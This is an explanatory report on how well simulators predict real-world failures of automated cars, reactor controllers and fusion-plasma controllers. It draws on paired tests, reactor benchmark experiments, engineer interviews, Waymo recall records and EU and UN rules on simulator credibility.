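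- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** a real car drives round the room, but its software receives simulated sensor data. Motion-tracking cameras keep the simulated car in the same position as the real one.
- **Mixed reality:** a real car uses its own sensors, and a program adds simulated obstacles to their data.
- **Real driving:** the car, sensors and obstacles are all real.

The tests covered two driving systems. One was a neural network trained on real images to steer directly from the camera. The other was a conventional program that detected obstacles with the laser sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table shows the number of failed runs.

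| System and course | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easier course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Laser system, easier course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
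| Laser system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Laser system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the easier course, every method led to the same conclusion. On the harder course, software-in-the-loop testing produced only false alarms for the camera network and missed every failure of the laser system. In the unfamiliar room, it made the camera network look more reliable than it was.

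Sensing errors appear to have mattered more than actuation errors. The fully simulated car turned left with a radius 45% too small, and using a real car removed this error. The camera network still failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs on the harder course, but passed all five once it received real camera images.

The researchers bypassed the laser system's sensor and gave its planner the exact obstacle positions. The system then passed all eight runs on the harder course, both in simulation and on the real car, so its earlier failures came from sensing.

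Each comparison uses only a few runs. If the laser system had the same failure rate in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 and 4 of 8 would still occur about one time in 13. Under the same assumption for the camera network, a split as uneven as 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 would occur one time in 126.

Even when two methods result in a failure, the cause may differ. The real car hit a different obstacle with simulated sensor data than in real driving, but hit the same one in mixed reality.

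Mixed reality had an advantage in this comparison because it shared the car, the room and most of the sensor data with real driving. Only the obstacles were simulated, and they didn't move. Their placement was less accurate at greater distances. With two obstacles, the overlap between their simulated and real outlines in the camera image fell from 75% at 40 centimetres to 29% at 160 centimetres.

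Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the small car, simple tracks and imperfect simulated images may have exaggerated the gap. Sensing may also be less important in fast driving, where tyre grip and delays matter more.

### What researchers usually measure

The 2026 mapping study covers 235 peer-reviewed papers on driving published since 2018. Of these, 179 (76%) address ways to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Many compare simulated data with matching real data, but few report results at several stages between the sensor input and the final test result.

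Lambertenghi and colleagues group the main measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one family, and only three covered all four. Twenty-six studies reported collision rates, and eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

A study can measure several families without showing how they are connected. For example, it might report that a new camera model produces more realistic images and that the simulated car stays closer to the real car's path. But the path could have improved because the tyre model was changed at the same time. To link the more realistic images to the better path, researchers would have to change only the camera model and repeat the test. The mapping study could not determine how many papers had established such links.

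Recordings of real driving can show whether a simulated camera produces realistic images, but not how errors build up in closed loop.

The mapping study calls for paired tests, with the full table of passes and failures reported separately for routine scenarios and for those close to the pass/fail boundary. Otherwise, thousands of easy passes could hide disagreement in the difficult cases.

### Ways to reduce the gap

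**Calibration** means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match. For a car, engineers might adjust tyre stiffness, friction and the delay before the brakes respond. Maghsoumi and Fallah say that calibration reduces large errors in vehicle motion, but that one set of values cannot account for changes in speed, temperature and road surface. In the four-way comparison, the simulated car's turning radius was 14% too small for right turns and 45% too small for left turns. The researchers suspect that its developers had calibrated it on right turns.

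**Randomising parameters** is mainly a training method. The simulator varies friction, sensor noise and other values from run to run, so the controller cannot rely on one set of values. According to Maghsoumi and Fallah, this makes controllers more tolerant of moderate simulator errors, but too much variation makes them overcautious. Randomisation also doesn't remove delays on the real computer.

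Testers can use the same idea to find uncertain verdicts. In the braking example, varying the reaction time between 0.15 and 0.30 seconds produces both passes and collisions, so the tester needs to measure the reaction time more accurately before trusting either result. This method works only for effects that the simulator includes.

**Mixed reality** has the best evidence of reaching the same verdicts as real-world tests, since it matched the number of real failures in every row of the four-way comparison. It also lets a tester put a simulated pedestrian in front of a real car without risking anyone's life. But it needs a real vehicle and runs in real time, and the car can still crash into real objects or roll over.

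Testing in several simulators can help filter out false alarms. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping networks failed in two simulators at once. They then checked a sample of the failures in a third simulator and confirmed 70% of them, compared with 47% for searches that used one simulator. Part of this difference arises because failures from the single-simulator searches had to recur in both other simulators to count as confirmed. The researchers did not check any of the failures on a real car.

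Requiring simulators to agree on a failure can increase false confidence in the controller, because the search gives lower priority to a scenario that fails in only one of them, even though that failure may be real. A tester more worried about missed failures could investigate every scenario that fails in any simulator and accept more false alarms. Neither approach will find a failure that depends on something all the simulators leave out.

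*SimFusion* saves time by running some scenarios in a low-fidelity simulator instead of a high-fidelity one. A program predicts from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators will agree, and uses the low-fidelity one only when it predicts agreement with high confidence. With the same time budget, this found 2.1 times as many failures as using the high-fidelity simulator alone. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and reran them in the high-fidelity one, 20% of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed. The method is useful for finding failures, but a pass in the low-fidelity simulator is weak evidence of safety.

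### Simulated runs that disagree with each other

The same scenario can pass in one simulated run and fail in the next, even with the same random seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running at the same time among the possible causes. For example, if the controller and the simulator run as separate programs, a braking command may arrive one time step later in one run than in another.

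Software testers call such tests flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which one-third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky.

Random variation can look like a reality gap. Suppose a scenario fails 30% of the time both in simulation and on the real car. One simulated run and one real run will then agree with probability

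0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58

so they give different verdicts 42% of the time, even though the simulator has the correct failure rate. Stocco and colleagues ran each altered-image test once in simulation and once on the track, so some of their mismatches may be due to chance. Repeating each test in both settings would let a tester compare failure rates instead of single verdicts.

Testers also have to decide how many times a failure must recur before they count it. In their study of several simulators, Sorokin and colleagues repeated each selected failure five times and counted it only if every run failed. This rule gives engineers failures they can reliably reproduce, but it has about a two-in-three chance of rejecting a scenario that fails in 80% of runs. A scenario that fails in 20% of runs would pass all five about a third of the time.

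Flaky simulators also cause problems for searches that return to an earlier point by replaying the same random seeds, as some adaptive stress tests do. A tester can check for flakiness by replaying a few runs before the search. But repeating a test does not correct a constant error, such as the wrong road friction, which can produce the same wrong result every time.

### From mild tests to accidents

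The conditions in these paired tests were much milder than those in a serious accident. The car in the 2021 study drove on a track without traffic and had a top speed of about 5 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 14 centimetres during a 0.1-second delay, compared with 3 metres at 108 km/h. The obstacles in the 2025 study stood still. Small cars also don't reproduce the suspension or weight distribution of full-size ones.

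Testers can use full-size cars, but they have to avoid the most dangerous conditions, as Chandra Shekar and colleagues did with their two real J-turns. In the invented table, testers who repeated on the real car only the 960 tests that passed in simulation would find the 20 failures the simulator missed. But they wouldn't know how many of the 40 simulated failures were real, so they couldn't work out what share of the real failures the simulator had found.

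Racing comes closer to accident conditions because the cars drive near the limit of their grip, where a small modelling error can cause a sudden loss of control. Maghsoumi and Fallah describe a recurring problem in which the controller that ranks highest in simulation does worse than others on a real car, typically because it has learned to exploit the simulator's unrealistically smooth motion or perfect sensing. A simulator may therefore be unreliable even for choosing between two controllers. The six racing studies they compare all used scaled-down cars.

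For some controlled systems, there are almost no real data from extreme conditions. Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues (2024) note in *Software Engineering for Robotics* that this makes it difficult to validate simulators for robots in space or severe disaster areas, or to understand the simulators' reality gaps. Reactor accidents present a similar problem, and reactor models also have gaps.

Testers therefore have to infer how well a simulator would predict an accident from how well it predicts milder events. The inference is stronger if they have compared the simulator with real vehicles under increasingly harsh conditions and the same physics still applies in the accident. If a simulator correctly predicts braking distances at 30, 50 and 70 km/h on wet and dry roads, that is fairly good evidence that it can predict them at 90 km/h. It is much weaker evidence that the simulator can predict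 a spin, because sliding tyres behave differently from tyres that still grip the road.

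## Checking simulator results on reactors and fusion machines

Reactor engineers call their simulation programs codes, and they compare each code's predictions with experiments before relying on it. *Applicability Enhancement of SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Computer Code to Lead Fast Reactor Systems* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for a lead-cooled reactor that Westinghouse is designing.

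### Component experiments and test loops

Engineers list the physical processes that matter in an accident and note how well they understand each one. They then verify the simulator's code by comparing its results with known answers to idealised problems, to show that it solves its equations correctly. They also validate the code by comparing its results with measurements.

Some validation experiments isolate a single process, such as steam condensing on a wall. Others combine several processes in a physical model of the whole plant, often with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The validation report for GOTHIC, the code used in the NAMAC pump-failure tests, covers 83 experiments and test problems. GOTHIC's developers also run 40 standard problems on every new version.

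A code can model each process well and still make mistakes when the processes interact. Liao and colleagues describe a test of SAS4A/SASSYS-1, a code for reactors cooled by liquid metal, against a large Italian test loop called CIRCE. In the test, the forced flow stopped and natural circulation took over, with hot coolant rising and cooler coolant sinking, so that it kept moving without a pump. The code predicted the natural circulation reasonably well but was less accurate about the change from forced flow, which is when a controller responding to a pump failure would have to act.

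In an experiment on overheated fuel, the same code predicted that 46% of the trapped gas would escape, compared with a measured 38%. Liao and colleagues call this reasonable because the measurement was very uncertain. Agreement "within uncertainty" is hard to interpret without knowing how large the uncertainty is.

### Deliberate accidents at EBR-II

The best-known whole-reactor data for sodium-cooled designs come from EBR-II, the reactor in the NAMAC simulations. Its operators ran nearly sixty shutdown heat removal tests, most of which cut the coolant flow or stopped heat removal.

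Two of the most severe shutdown heat removal tests at the EBR-II reactor became standard tests for simulation codes. In SHRT-17, on 20 June 1984, Argonne National Laboratory switched off the main coolant pumps and fully inserted the control rods at the same moment. Sumner and Wei (2012), in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*, describe it as a demonstration that natural circulation could cool the reactor. In SHRT-45R, the engineers disabled the automatic shutdown before stopping the pumps. The reactor heated up, and the expansion of its fuel and core helped reduce the power without the control rods.

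*EBR-II Passive Safety Demonstration Tests Benchmark Analyses* (Briggs, Del Nevo and colleagues, 2017) describes a project for the IAEA in which 19 organisations from 11 countries simulated both tests. None of them saw the measurements until everyone had finished a first set of calculations in February 2014. This made the first phase a stricter check than most, because nobody could adjust a model to fit the measurements.

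*Analysis of the EBR-II SHRT-45R Unprotected Loss of Flow Experiment*, which was part of this project, found errors of about 1% in the main nuclear quantities. The heat and flow calculations were less accurate, consistently overestimating the temperature of the coolant leaving the core and distributing the flow incorrectly, for reasons the researchers could not easily explain. A wrong flow distribution can hide a part of the core that receives too little coolant, so overestimating the temperature is not necessarily cautious.

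*Benchmark of GOTHIC to EBR-II SHRT-17 and SHRT-45R Tests* (Lane, Link and colleagues, 2020) reports better results for GOTHIC. The code matched the size and trend of the measurements, and experimental uncertainty and the model's assumptions could explain the remaining differences. Some of those assumptions concerned coolant leakage between parts of the reactor, which nobody had measured well during the tests, so a modeller has some freedom to choose values that improve the fit. The IAEA had also published its benchmark report by then, so the comparison was probably not blind.

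Argonne National Laboratory's *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with EBR-II Tests Performed During the SHRT Testing Program* covers a wider range of events, including losses of heat removal and power changes caused by adjusting the flow of sodium and feedwater. The researchers found good overall agreement in flow, power and temperature. They traced the remaining differences to approximations in the model, uncertain component behaviour and instrument errors.

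This evidence applies less directly to a simplified model. Lin and colleagues tested NAMAC with a five-channel GOTHIC model of EBR-II, which they compared with a validated model in another code on three transients (temporary changes in the plant's state).

### Familiar accidents and unfamiliar control actions

Engineers validate a simulation code for particular events. Under the NRC's review guidance, for example, reviewers judge whether a model is adequate for "the accident under consideration". A learned controller can respond to a familiar accident with an unfamiliar sequence of actions, and the plant's behavior may then depend on physics that the validation tests barely covered.

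Natural circulation is a simple example. If buoyancy supplies 1% of the pressure that drives coolant round a loop at full pump speed, and a code overestimates buoyancy by 30%, the predicted total driving pressure is 0.3% too high. Flow varies roughly with the square root of pressure, so the predicted flow is 0.15% too high, an error most experiments would not detect.

If the pump stops, buoyancy has to overcome all the friction in the loop:

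BΔT = Kw² and Q = cwΔT, so w³ = BQ/(cK)

Here w is the flow, ΔT is the temperature difference between the hot and cold sides, B is the buoyancy pressure per degree, K is the friction coefficient, Q is the heat added per second and c is the coolant's heat capacity. If B is 30% too high, the code predicts a flow about 9% too high and a temperature difference about 8% too low.

SHRT-17 would expose such an error, because it tested natural circulation. But in both EBR-II tests, the power fell to the low level of heat that fuel gives off after a shutdown, so neither test covers a controller that tries to keep the reactor producing power on natural circulation. The pumps also stopped only once in each test, while a learned controller might restart a pump halfway through or speed up two pumps in turn. The same pump speeds can have different effects at different times, because hot and cold sodium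 can form layers in the pool, and the positions of those layers depend on the earlier flow.

Training can make the problem worse. If a code underestimates temperatures in some unusual state, training can push a controller rewarded for high power towards that state. The controller may then spend more time in badly modelled states than a person following a written procedure would.

Testers can look for this by recording the power, flow and rates of change in each simulated run and comparing them with the ranges in the validation tests. Developers can also end a training run and penalize the controller whenever it leaves those ranges. However, staying within each range is not enough, because a controller can combine two values that no experiment tested together.

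### Running a submarine reactor without pumps

Losing a coolant pump can force a submarine's reactor to shut down, which may be safe for the reactor but dangerous for the vessel. In the 2026 conference paper *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues investigated whether a learned controller could instead keep a reactor running at reduced power on natural circulation.

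They simulated a simplified cooling loop with two branches. Each branch had a heat exchanger and four heaters, which stood in for the reactor. At every time step, the controller received seven numbers: the loop's tilt angle, plus the current and two previous temperatures in each branch. It then chose which of the eight heaters to switch on. It earned a point for each heater it switched on and a penalty whenever the temperature reached the limit.

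Tilting the loop changes the flow and can push an uncontrolled loop over its temperature limit. The trained controller kept the temperature below the limit from different starting temperatures, including at tilts of 35 and 50 degrees. In a separate run, the researchers tilted the loop by 35 degrees and later injected a heat exchanger fault. The controller responded to each change by using fewer heaters.

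The researchers altered the controller's temperature readings to see how much error it could tolerate. An algorithm chose the alterations that would make the controller's choice of action most uncertain.

| Largest error in the readings | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 K | The level used in training |
| 4 K | Temperature stayed below the limit after the initial transient |
| Higher levels | Temperature exceeded the limit |

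A controller trained on unaltered readings performed worse as the errors grew. A controller trained with random errors was more cautious and used fewer heaters near the limit.

It is encouraging that the controller tolerated four times the error used in training, but the 4 K result excludes the initial transient, when temperatures change fastest. The test also changed only the readings, not the simulated physics, although Montana and colleagues present it as a check on modelling errors. If the flow in a real loop were weaker than in the simulation, each heater would raise the temperature more, and the effect would take longer to reach the thermometer, a delay that an error in the readings does not reproduce.

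The heat exchanger fault comes closer to testing modelling error, but it is a single example. A fuller test would vary the friction, the cooling capacity and the delay in the simulator until the controller broke the limit. The researchers had no plant data to show how large those variations should be.

They also trained a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to imitate the controller using only the two current temperatures. It chose the same action as the controller up to 97% of the time. The rules showed that the controller would switch on all the heaters if one branch were much hotter than the other. The researchers consider this a minor concern because the physics of the simulated loop prevents such a difference. However, if one branch's thermometer stuck at a low value, the readings could differ that much while the other branch was close to its limit.

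### Remote control of Purdue's research reactor

PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, produces about as much power as 10 microwave ovens use, according to the university's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). In July 2026, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois announced that they had adjusted the reactor's power automatically from Idaho.

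Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a system that moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small changes in power. The team first used a digital control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning. It is unclear from the description whether the model chose the rod movements itself or adjusted the existing loop.

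PUR-1's own safety systems could override the remote commands throughout. The announcement doesn't report how far the rod could move, how much the power varied or how closely the power matched the predictions, so readers can't tell whether the learned component improved on the ordinary loop. The experiment demonstrated steady operation and included no accident or injected fault.

The system also used PUR-1's digital twin, a simulation that exchanges data with the reactor as it runs. Theos and colleagues' design requirements for such twins include accuracy above 90% and forecasts that reach far enough ahead to evaluate an action before the reactor takes it. They report good agreement with measurements and tested short-term forecasts over a full operating cycle. In an earlier study, researchers used the twin to test an algorithm that predicted changes in a measure of how steadily the reactor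 produces power. Purdue University reports that the algorithm was 99% accurate.

These results are difficult to apply to accidents, partly because fresh measurements keep correcting the twin. Suppose a model's error grows by one percentage point per minute. With corrections every second, the error never exceeds about 0.02 points, but after an hour without them it reaches 60 points. Someone simulating an accident in advance has no measurements of that accident to correct the model. PUR-1 also produces too little heat to test much of the physics of overheated fuel in a power reactor.

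### Learned control of fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma (a hot, electrically charged gas) in a ring-shaped chamber. Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that detailed simulations can take days or months. A controller therefore needs much faster models.

In 2022, Degrave and colleagues trained a neural network in a simulator, then used it to control the magnetic coils that shape the real plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland.

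*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general framework called PACMAN. It checks incoming measurements, runs the learned models, calculates commands and applies limits to them before sending them to the machine. The paper describes five experiments on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego.

| Purpose | Learned part | How the system chose commands |
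|---|---|---|
| Control the plasma's pressure and the barriers that keep heat in | Networks trained in a simulator called RAPTOR | The networks set the heating power |
| Avoid tearing modes, a type of instability | A network that predicts their probability | Fixed thresholds redirected microwave beams |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | A network that predicts their probability | A separate controller used the prediction |
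| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | A network that detects the waves | A proportional rule set the power of the particle beams |
| Reach a target density and rotation | A network that condenses the plasma's state to about 10 numbers | An optimisation program set the heating and gas |

Only the first experiment left the heating decisions entirely to learned networks, within fixed safety limits. One network analyzed the heat barriers and selected one of three others to set the power. In the other experiments, conventional rules acted on the learned part's output, so a tester would have to examine both together.

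In the tearing-mode experiment, when the predicted probability of an instability passed 10%, one microwave source turned towards the part of the plasma where the instability forms. A second followed at 20%. gHale quotes Farre-Kaga as saying that the prediction came about 200 milliseconds in advance. Steering the beams takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, which leaves about 100 milliseconds to spare. Smoothing the prediction to avoid reacting to one bad reading uses up some of that time.

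### Limits around PACMAN

PACMAN checks for problems such as an outdated measurement or a temperature at or below zero. If an essential measurement is missing, the model normally doesn't run and its controller sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. It also enforces minimum and maximum values for heating power, gas flow, mirror angles and coil currents.

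These limits protect the equipment from extreme commands, but a series of permitted commands can still destabilise the plasma. A slowly drifting sensor would also pass the simple checks. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that sending no command can sometimes be more dangerous than sending a bad one. They suggest that a future version could shut the plasma down in a controlled way instead. PACMAN is too slow for some sudden plasma movements, which can develop in less than a millisecond.

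The developers built in an option to replace the edge-burst prediction with a preset signal, so they can test how the receiving controller responds without waiting for an instability. This tests the connection between the programs separately from the network's accuracy, and it is a form of fault injection if the signal is wrong.

### Simulated and measured plasma behaviour

The five experiments show that learned components can work on a real tokamak, but they provide less evidence of the simulators' accuracy. Rothstein and colleagues show measurements and commands from one run of the controller trained in RAPTOR, but do not compare them with the simulator's predictions. The controller may have succeeded because RAPTOR was accurate, or because feedback corrected for RAPTOR's errors.

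The paper also describes the experiments as successful examples and gives no failure rates. Calculating one would require the total number of attempts, including those in which the network performed badly or an error check stopped it from running.

If the tearing-mode controller predicts an instability and redirects the beams, and no instability appears, the prediction may have been right or a false alarm. To investigate, researchers can repeat the same plasma conditions with the controller switched off. If tearing modes appear in 15 of 20 runs without the controller and in 3 of 20 with it, that is good evidence that it helps. Reactor operators can't make the same comparison, because they would have to deliberately leave an emergency unanswered.

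### Learning from real failures

A research tokamak can run again after losing its plasma, so engineers can collect data on failures as well as successes. The network that predicts edge bursts learned from more than a decade of DIII-D experiments. Rothstein told gHale that researchers can install a model one week and a retrained version the next.

If a tokamak controller loses the plasma in 5% of runs, engineers would have about 20 failures after 400 runs, enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of about 22%. They could also simulate all 400 runs and count how many of the real failures the simulator predicted. The dataset would include enough failures to show directly whether the simulator gives false confidence.

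Power reactors can provide data on routine power changes and ordinary equipment faults, but almost none on serious accidents. The EBR-II tests came unusually close to a serious accident. They are strong evidence that a code can predict some severe events that end safely, but they include no examples of the fuel damage that a failure criterion is meant to prevent.

Fusion may lose some of this advantage as the machines grow. The method behind DIII-D's pressure controller was first developed for DEMO, a planned fusion power plant. A larger plasma stores more energy, which can damage the machine if the plasma is lost suddenly. Engineers working on larger machines would therefore have to rely more on simulations and on data from smaller tokamaks, where the plasma may behave differently.

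## Engineers' accounts, accident records and regulators' requirements

Published experiments rarely show how companies combine these tests or decide when they have tested enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop and test automated driving systems, each at a different company. The interviewees worked in China, Sweden, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, six of them at companies with more than 10,000 employees. Each interview lasted about an hour.

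### How engineers use simulation

Eight of the nine described testing in stages, from a fully simulated car to the actual software, then real hardware and finally a whole vehicle. They don't always follow this order, and may go back to an earlier stage when the software changes. They use simulation to run many scenarios and to try rare or dangerous ones. Two wanted to move suitable tests into simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes hazardous. They still use physical tests when the result depends on hardware, communication delays or how real sensors behave.

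The engineers judge a simulator's fidelity by the purpose of the test. A simulator that gives the software the exact position of every traffic cone may be good enough to test whether the car steers around them, but it can't test whether the cameras would detect the cones at dusk. Several interviewees considered perception the hardest part to simulate, because lighting, shadows and reflections affect it and its errors carry over into planning and control.

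Even a perfect simulator can test the wrong version of the software. One engineer said that a neural network may behave differently after it is converted to run on a car's smaller computer. Engineers often store the network's numbers less precisely or remove some of its connections to save memory and time, so they need to repeat the simulated tests on the converted network. Another engineer described serious failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under the same conditions, a problem for which no one had a general solution.

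The companies use a mix of requirements, coverage measures, mileage targets and engineering experience to decide when to stop testing. Two interviewees said that time and resources also limit how much they test. No interviewee described an established way to tell when a set of scenarios covers enough, and one said that "safe enough" is still hard to define.

Song and colleagues did not watch any tests or inspect test records, so the interviews can't show how well simulation predicted real failures at these companies. The researchers found seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts, and even a random sample of nine would be too small to measure how common a practice is. If none of the nine mentioned a practice, up to 28% of the industry's testers could be using it, at 95% confidence. The interviews are better evidence of how engineers reason and of problems that occur somewhere.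 A single credible account of a network that changed after conversion is a good reason to check for the same problem elsewhere.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Recall filings are a useful check on engineers' accounts, because US manufacturers have to report safety defects whether or not their tests predicted them. Several recent examples come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo has thousands of driverless cars on public roads, so it has more opportunities to fail there than a company with a small trial fleet.

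The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first investigated Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus that had its stop arm out and lights flashing. Waymo told the agency that it had finished updating the software on 17 November. It filed a recall in December. The recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

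On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate. The inquiry is not a finding that the cars are defective. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

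The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. Waymo's fleet was growing, so its cars probably met more school buses after the update. For example, if there were 10 incidents in 2 million miles before an update and 15 in 10 million miles after it, 60% of the incidents would have happened after the update, but the rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5 per million miles. Outsiders can't calculate Waymo's rates because the total number of incidents is not public, but the later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the failure.

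### Closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis and paused its freeway service after more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed construction zones, according to Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). The software had failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures, ABC7 Los Angeles reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

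In November, Waymo recalled its cars for a similar problem, this time all 4,488 of them. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that the filing contained no final repair. A few days earlier, California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Officials said three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

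On the same day, Waymo filed another recall because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Engineers could have foreseen both closed lanes and police signals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) does not apply to Waymo's American service, but its list of required tests includes roadworks marked by signs and cones, access restrictions and stop instructions from officers. One entry on such a list can cover thousands of different layouts, so a car that handles some arrangements of cones may still drive through others.

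It is unclear from public accounts of these failures whether Waymo had simulated the conditions beforehand, or how it used simulation to check its repairs. Its engineers may never have simulated the layouts that caused trouble, in which case they would need more scenarios. The simulated cones may have been easier to recognise than real ones, which would call for a better simulator. Or the engineers may have seen similar failures in simulation and judged them rare enough to accept, which would call for a stricter standard.

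### Checking a repair in simulation

Engineers often check a repair by rebuilding the incident from the car's recorded sensor data. They first confirm that the old software fails in the rebuilt scene, then run the new version. If the old software passes, the scene is missing whatever caused the failure.

The test becomes less certain once the new version behaves differently. Suppose the old software drove into a closed lane and the new version stops at the first cone. The simulator has to generate camera images from a place where the real car never stopped and model how the drivers behind would react. Some simulators do this with neural networks trained on recordings. A successful repair usually makes the car leave the recorded path, and Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that matching the recording does not show that such a simulator is accurate off that path.

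Engineers also need to test more than the original incident, because an update can fix one arrangement of cones without fixing another. They can move the cones, change the light and add traffic, then search for failures in the updated version. In the ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues, a changed collision-avoidance system looked much safer until the researchers retrained the adversary against it.

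### Replaying fatal crashes

Developers can also simulate how their software would have handled crashes between human drivers. In 2021, Waymo researchers published reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software and ran each crash again. When the software replaced the driver who started the crash, it avoided all 52 collisions. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of 39 collisions and made another 10% less severe.

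The perfect score in the first group is a fairly weak result, because drivers who start fatal crashes are often speeding, drunk or running a red light, and software that obeys traffic law would seldom get into the same position. The second group is a harder test because the software has to respond to someone else's mistake.

The main weakness of crash replay is that it keeps the other road users' behaviour fixed, although they might have acted differently. Suppose two cars collided at a crossing. In the replay, the automated car approaches more slowly than the human driver did and arrives one second later. The other car follows its original path and is already clear, so the replay counts the crash as avoided. But the other driver might have seen the automated car, braked and arrived a second later too, and the cars would still have collided. The error can also go the other way, if a driver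 with more time would have avoided a crash that still happens in the replay.

Testers can repeat each replay with a range of plausible reactions and report how often the result changes. This requires a model of how people behave in the last seconds before a crash, and there are few detailed recordings of that behaviour. Reconstructions from police reports add uncertainty because investigators have to estimate speeds and positions from the damage and the marks on the road.

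A set of human crashes also leaves out every journey that a person completed safely but on which the software would have crashed. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance, and the software would avoid 90 of them but cause 30 new ones, leaving 40 in total. Replaying the original 100 crashes would show a 90% reduction, while the true reduction is 60%. Waymo's recalls suggest that this matters in practice. Most human drivers recognise a closed lane, so records of human crashes are unlikely to reveal software that fails to recognise one.

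### European and UN rules on simulators

The European Commission requires manufacturers to show that a simulation is credible in five respects before its results can count towards approval of an automated vehicle.

| Property | Question | Example for a braking test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation do, and what are the risks of using it? | It models wet roads but not ice |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce measured data? | Its stopping distances are within 3% of those on a test track |
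| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Halving the time step does not change the result |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? | Testers know that the tyre model is unreliable above 100 km/h |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this vehicle and its operating conditions? | It includes the steep streets on the planned route |

Manufacturers must also keep every version of the simulator that produced certification data, and record how they validated its models and what errors they accepted. The approval authority examines this evidence. The assessment defines the range of uses the simulator's results can count for, so a simulator might qualify for braking on dry roads but not for detecting pedestrians at night. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, and they are still in force.

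*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises these rules as general, qualitative and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. It also argues that the EU rules and four other frameworks assess one model at a time, although a driving simulator combines many models, such as those of tyres, sensors and traffic. Each model may be accurate enough alone, but their errors can add up or, as in the earlier braking example, hide one another.

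The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Their simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, and the vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. A late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

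The rules contain fewer fixed pass/fail tests than traditional vehicle standards. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after the vehicles enter service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Japan's representative explained this approach to the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. The approach suits a technology that changes with every software update, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgment, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same safety case.

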